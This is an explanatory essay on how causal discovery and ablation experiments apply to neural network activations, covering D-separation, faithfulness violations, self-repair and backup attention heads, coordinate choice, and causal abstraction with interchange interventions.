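Suppose X is a prompt, Y is an activation that the network calculates from it, and Z is a later activation that depends on the prompt only through Y. The true graph is X → Y → Z, so X and Z are independent given Y. But Y and Z are also independent given X, because X determines Y. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses a chain like this to show that PC then deletes the true edge between Y and Z as well as the edge between X and Z, which leaves Z with no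 neighbours.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl introduced D-separation, with a capital D, in 1990 to predict these extra independencies. It works forward along the arrows, adding to the conditioning set every variable whose value that set determines, and then applies ordinary d-separation. Adding these variables is legitimate because their values can be calculated from the original set, so they provide no new information. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves that the same method works for a more general kind of graph.

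For example, let X be one word of a prompt, and let Y be an activation that depends only on that word. Two later activations, A and C, depend on Y and on separate, unrelated words. Ordinary d-separation leaves A and C connected given X, through the path A ← Y → C. Because X determines Y, the D-separation criterion adds Y to the conditioning set. This blocks the path and correctly implies that A and C are independent given X.

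Boeken and colleagues note that D-separation accounts for causes determining their effects, but not for effects determining their causes. In the earlier thermometer example, a perfect reading determines the temperature, so drink sales and electricity use are independent given the reading. D-separation would miss this independence because the temperature is the reading's parent.

Deterministic relations between variables also do not make the graph easier to infer. *Factored space models* (2024) considers a set of variables, their mean, and a third variable that depends on the mean plus noise. As with an exact natural latent, no graph is faithful to their distribution, because the third variable is independent of the set given the mean and independent of the mean given the set. The same problem arises whenever a researcher includes both a high-level feature and the activations from which she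 calculates it. Several variants of PC try to detect deterministic relations, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reports that the ones it surveys still identify only an equivalence class and do not allow for hidden common causes.

In a network, the input is a common cause of nearly every activation. If the researcher leaves it out of the analysis, two components that both respond to names will be dependent even if neither affects the other. If she conditions on the whole input, every activation becomes a constant and all the dependencies disappear.

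Near-copies are common too. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. When a layer adds little, the totals before and after it are almost the same. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that near-deterministic relations inside a group of variables do not necessarily prevent faithfulness between groups. Treating a whole layer as one variable would therefore remove some near-violations, but not the determinism between layers.

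### Training selects the weights

The earlier figures for how often random models nearly violate faithfulness apply to coefficients drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the network's error, so the strengths of different paths can become related. Paths could then cancel more or less often than they do in the random models.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured one case of systematic opposition. They gave language models prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which "Mary" should complete. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, raise the logit of "Mary", the score that the model converts into a probability. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, respond to that signal by lowering the logit.

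Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia series, all trained on the same data in the same order. Suppression lowered the margin of "Mary" over "John" by about 1.1 logits (25% of its final size) in the model with 410 million parameters, but by only 0.2 logits (5%) in the model with 12 billion.

Gupta and colleagues also followed four of the models through training. Suppression broadly rose and fell with how much more strongly the middle layers favoured "Mary" than the final output did. They suggest that suppression develops to correct this excess, but they observed training without manipulating it, so they cannot establish the cause. The amount of opposition thus depends on model size and training stage, and no single prior over weights would describe all these networks.

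### Self-repair

To find out what a component does, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another prompt. The model's answer may hardly change even when the component matters, because other parts of the network can make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Let x be a component's output, normally equal to some signal u, and let the final output be y = x + f(x, u).

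- **Erasure:** f = −x. A later component subtracts whatever the first one adds, so y is always zero.
- **Backup:** f is 0 while x equals u, and u otherwise. A second component supplies the signal only when the first one fails, so y always equals u.

Setting x to zero changes nothing under either erasure or backup. Erasure is the cancellation between two paths from the earlier linear examples. In a backup, the second path instead contributes nothing until the first one fails.

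McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer of attention heads, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads on ordinary text. Repair was partial and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one head's contribution shrinks the total, so the rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger.

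Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had identified the relevant heads. Ablating the three main heads that produce the name changed the margin by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating both sets together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

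Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that retrieve the name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits, then traced how much of that drop reached the output. The middle columns below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other components and normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
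| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

A researcher who looked only at the smaller model's output would conclude that these heads were slightly harmful. In the larger model, most of their effect is visible. The decline with size also appeared in a second series of models, but the evidence comes from a single task and from models far smaller than current commercial ones.

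Compensation could also be an artefact that any disturbance to the network would produce. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated part had computed. Compensation depended on what the part had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

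### Does the opposition exist before the ablation?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is mostly cancellation already present in the intact network. The researchers asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer.

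Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal in steps. Let d be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer and fitted a straight line,

E = b + γd,

where b and γ are constants for each component. A component that only reacts to damage should show no change until the signal falls far enough, then a rise. A fixed opposing path should give a straight line with negative γ, because it subtracts in proportion to the signal it receives.

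Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of d explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in responses at other values, depending on the model. γ tended to have a larger magnitude when the component's incoming weights aligned more closely with the core neurons' outgoing weights (rank correlation 0.73). Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights favoured or suppressed words like "true" and "false", so these counts do not show how common opposing paths are in the whole network.

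This account conflicts with the view that backups stay dormant until something fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. Their proof shows that such a case is possible, not that real backups are like this. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, but the rule does not explain the other three.

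### What interventions can settle

If changing one activation changes another, the first affects the second. This inference requires no assumption about independencies in the observed data. Concluding that a component has no role because ablating it changes nothing requires a version of faithfulness for interventions, namely that the component's effects do not cancel and that no other component takes over its role when it is ablated.

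Further experiments can relax this assumption. The researcher can expose a cancellation by ablating the first component while holding later ones at their normal values. In the smaller Pythia model, this reveals the heads' full direct effect of 0.5 logits, just as holding X₂ fixed revealed the direct effect of X₁ in the earlier three-variable example.

To expose a backup, a researcher has to remove the main component first. Gong and colleagues rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are gone. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance.

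The method requires the researcher to name the main heads in advance. Otherwise she would have to search through combinations of heads, as with the parity relations that only joint tests can detect. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

Sampling error is a smaller problem here than in observational data, because researchers can measure the effect of an ablation on a given prompt exactly, apart from rounding. But they usually average over prompts, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so they should also report how the effect varies across prompts.

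### Independence depends on the coordinates

Observational tests are also difficult because it is often unclear which quantities to treat as variables. A meaningful feature may correspond to a direction that combines many neurons rather than a single neuron.

Suppose two features U and V are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates,

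A = (U + V)/√2
B = (V − U)/√2.

A and B each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A researcher who records A and B finds a strong dependence, which she can remove by rotating back to U and V. The network's output need not change, since adjusting the weights that receive these values can compensate for the rotation.

Whether A and B are independent also depends on the choice of prompts. On a set of prompts where V also has variance 1, A and B would be independent, even with the same weights. If U and V were instead fair coin tosses with values 1 and −1, A and B would be uncorrelated but still dependent, because exactly one of them would be zero each time.

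### Testing a proposed variable

Causal abstraction avoids some of these difficulties by starting from a hypothesis. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a group of activations, and checks whether interventions on the variables and on their matching activations have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues' version is deterministic, so it does not depend on any pattern of independencies.

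One of their examples is a network that receives two pairs of shapes. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm first calculates whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether certain activations represent "the first pair matches", the researcher uses an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
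2. Run it on a source input whose first pair does not match, and record the chosen activations.
3. Run the base input again, but replace those activations with the recorded values.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "true". The hypothesis passes if the network's answer is also "true".

If the feature is a direction spread over several neurons, she rotates the coordinates, replaces only the relevant coordinate, and rotates back. In the example with U and V, replacing A alone would alter both features.

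Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Like the error of an approximate mediator, it needs a baseline. Suppose there are three equally likely shapes, so each pair matches a third of the time, and the network always solves the task. Replacing activations that have no effect leaves the network's answer unchanged. That answer still agrees with the algorithm's whenever the first pair matches in both the base and the source, or in neither. This happens 5/9 of the time, so irrelevant activations would score 56%.

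Geiger and colleagues also give a more general measure of approximate agreement. The researcher chooses how to compare the results, how often each intervention should occur, and how to summarise the comparisons. For example, suppose an algorithm rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them, and we compare its answer with the true sum, also rounded down. If every final digit is equally likely, the answers differ by 10 in 45% of cases and agree otherwise, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. An average can therefore hide rare failures, and its value depends on which inputs the researcher considers likely.

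High accuracy is good evidence that the chosen activations carry the proposed variable on inputs like those tested. This conclusion does not require faithfulness, and neither does checking a natural latent. Other activations may also carry the same variable. Low accuracy does not prove that the chosen activations are irrelevant, since later components may restore the original answer after the replacement.

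### Has anyone inferred a graph from activations?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used independence tests to infer a graph or a latent variable from a trained network's activations and also checked for near-violations. The closest work, *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026), fits a directed graph by numerical optimisation rather than independence tests. The graph's variables are features extracted from GPT-2 Medium with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features at a time.

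The graphs contained 5–6% of the possible edges and were stable across repeated runs. Meherab and colleagues compared the downstream effects of interventions chosen using the graphs with those of random interventions. The graphs scored 5.65 on their measure, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline. This is evidence that the graphs identify influential features, but a graph could score well and still lack many true edges, including any hidden by cancellation.

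Trained networks would still be a good place to measure how often near-violations occur, because a researcher could test for direct effects by changing one feature and checking whether a second changes while the rest are held fixed. She could then count how many of those effects leave a conditional dependence too small for PC to detect.
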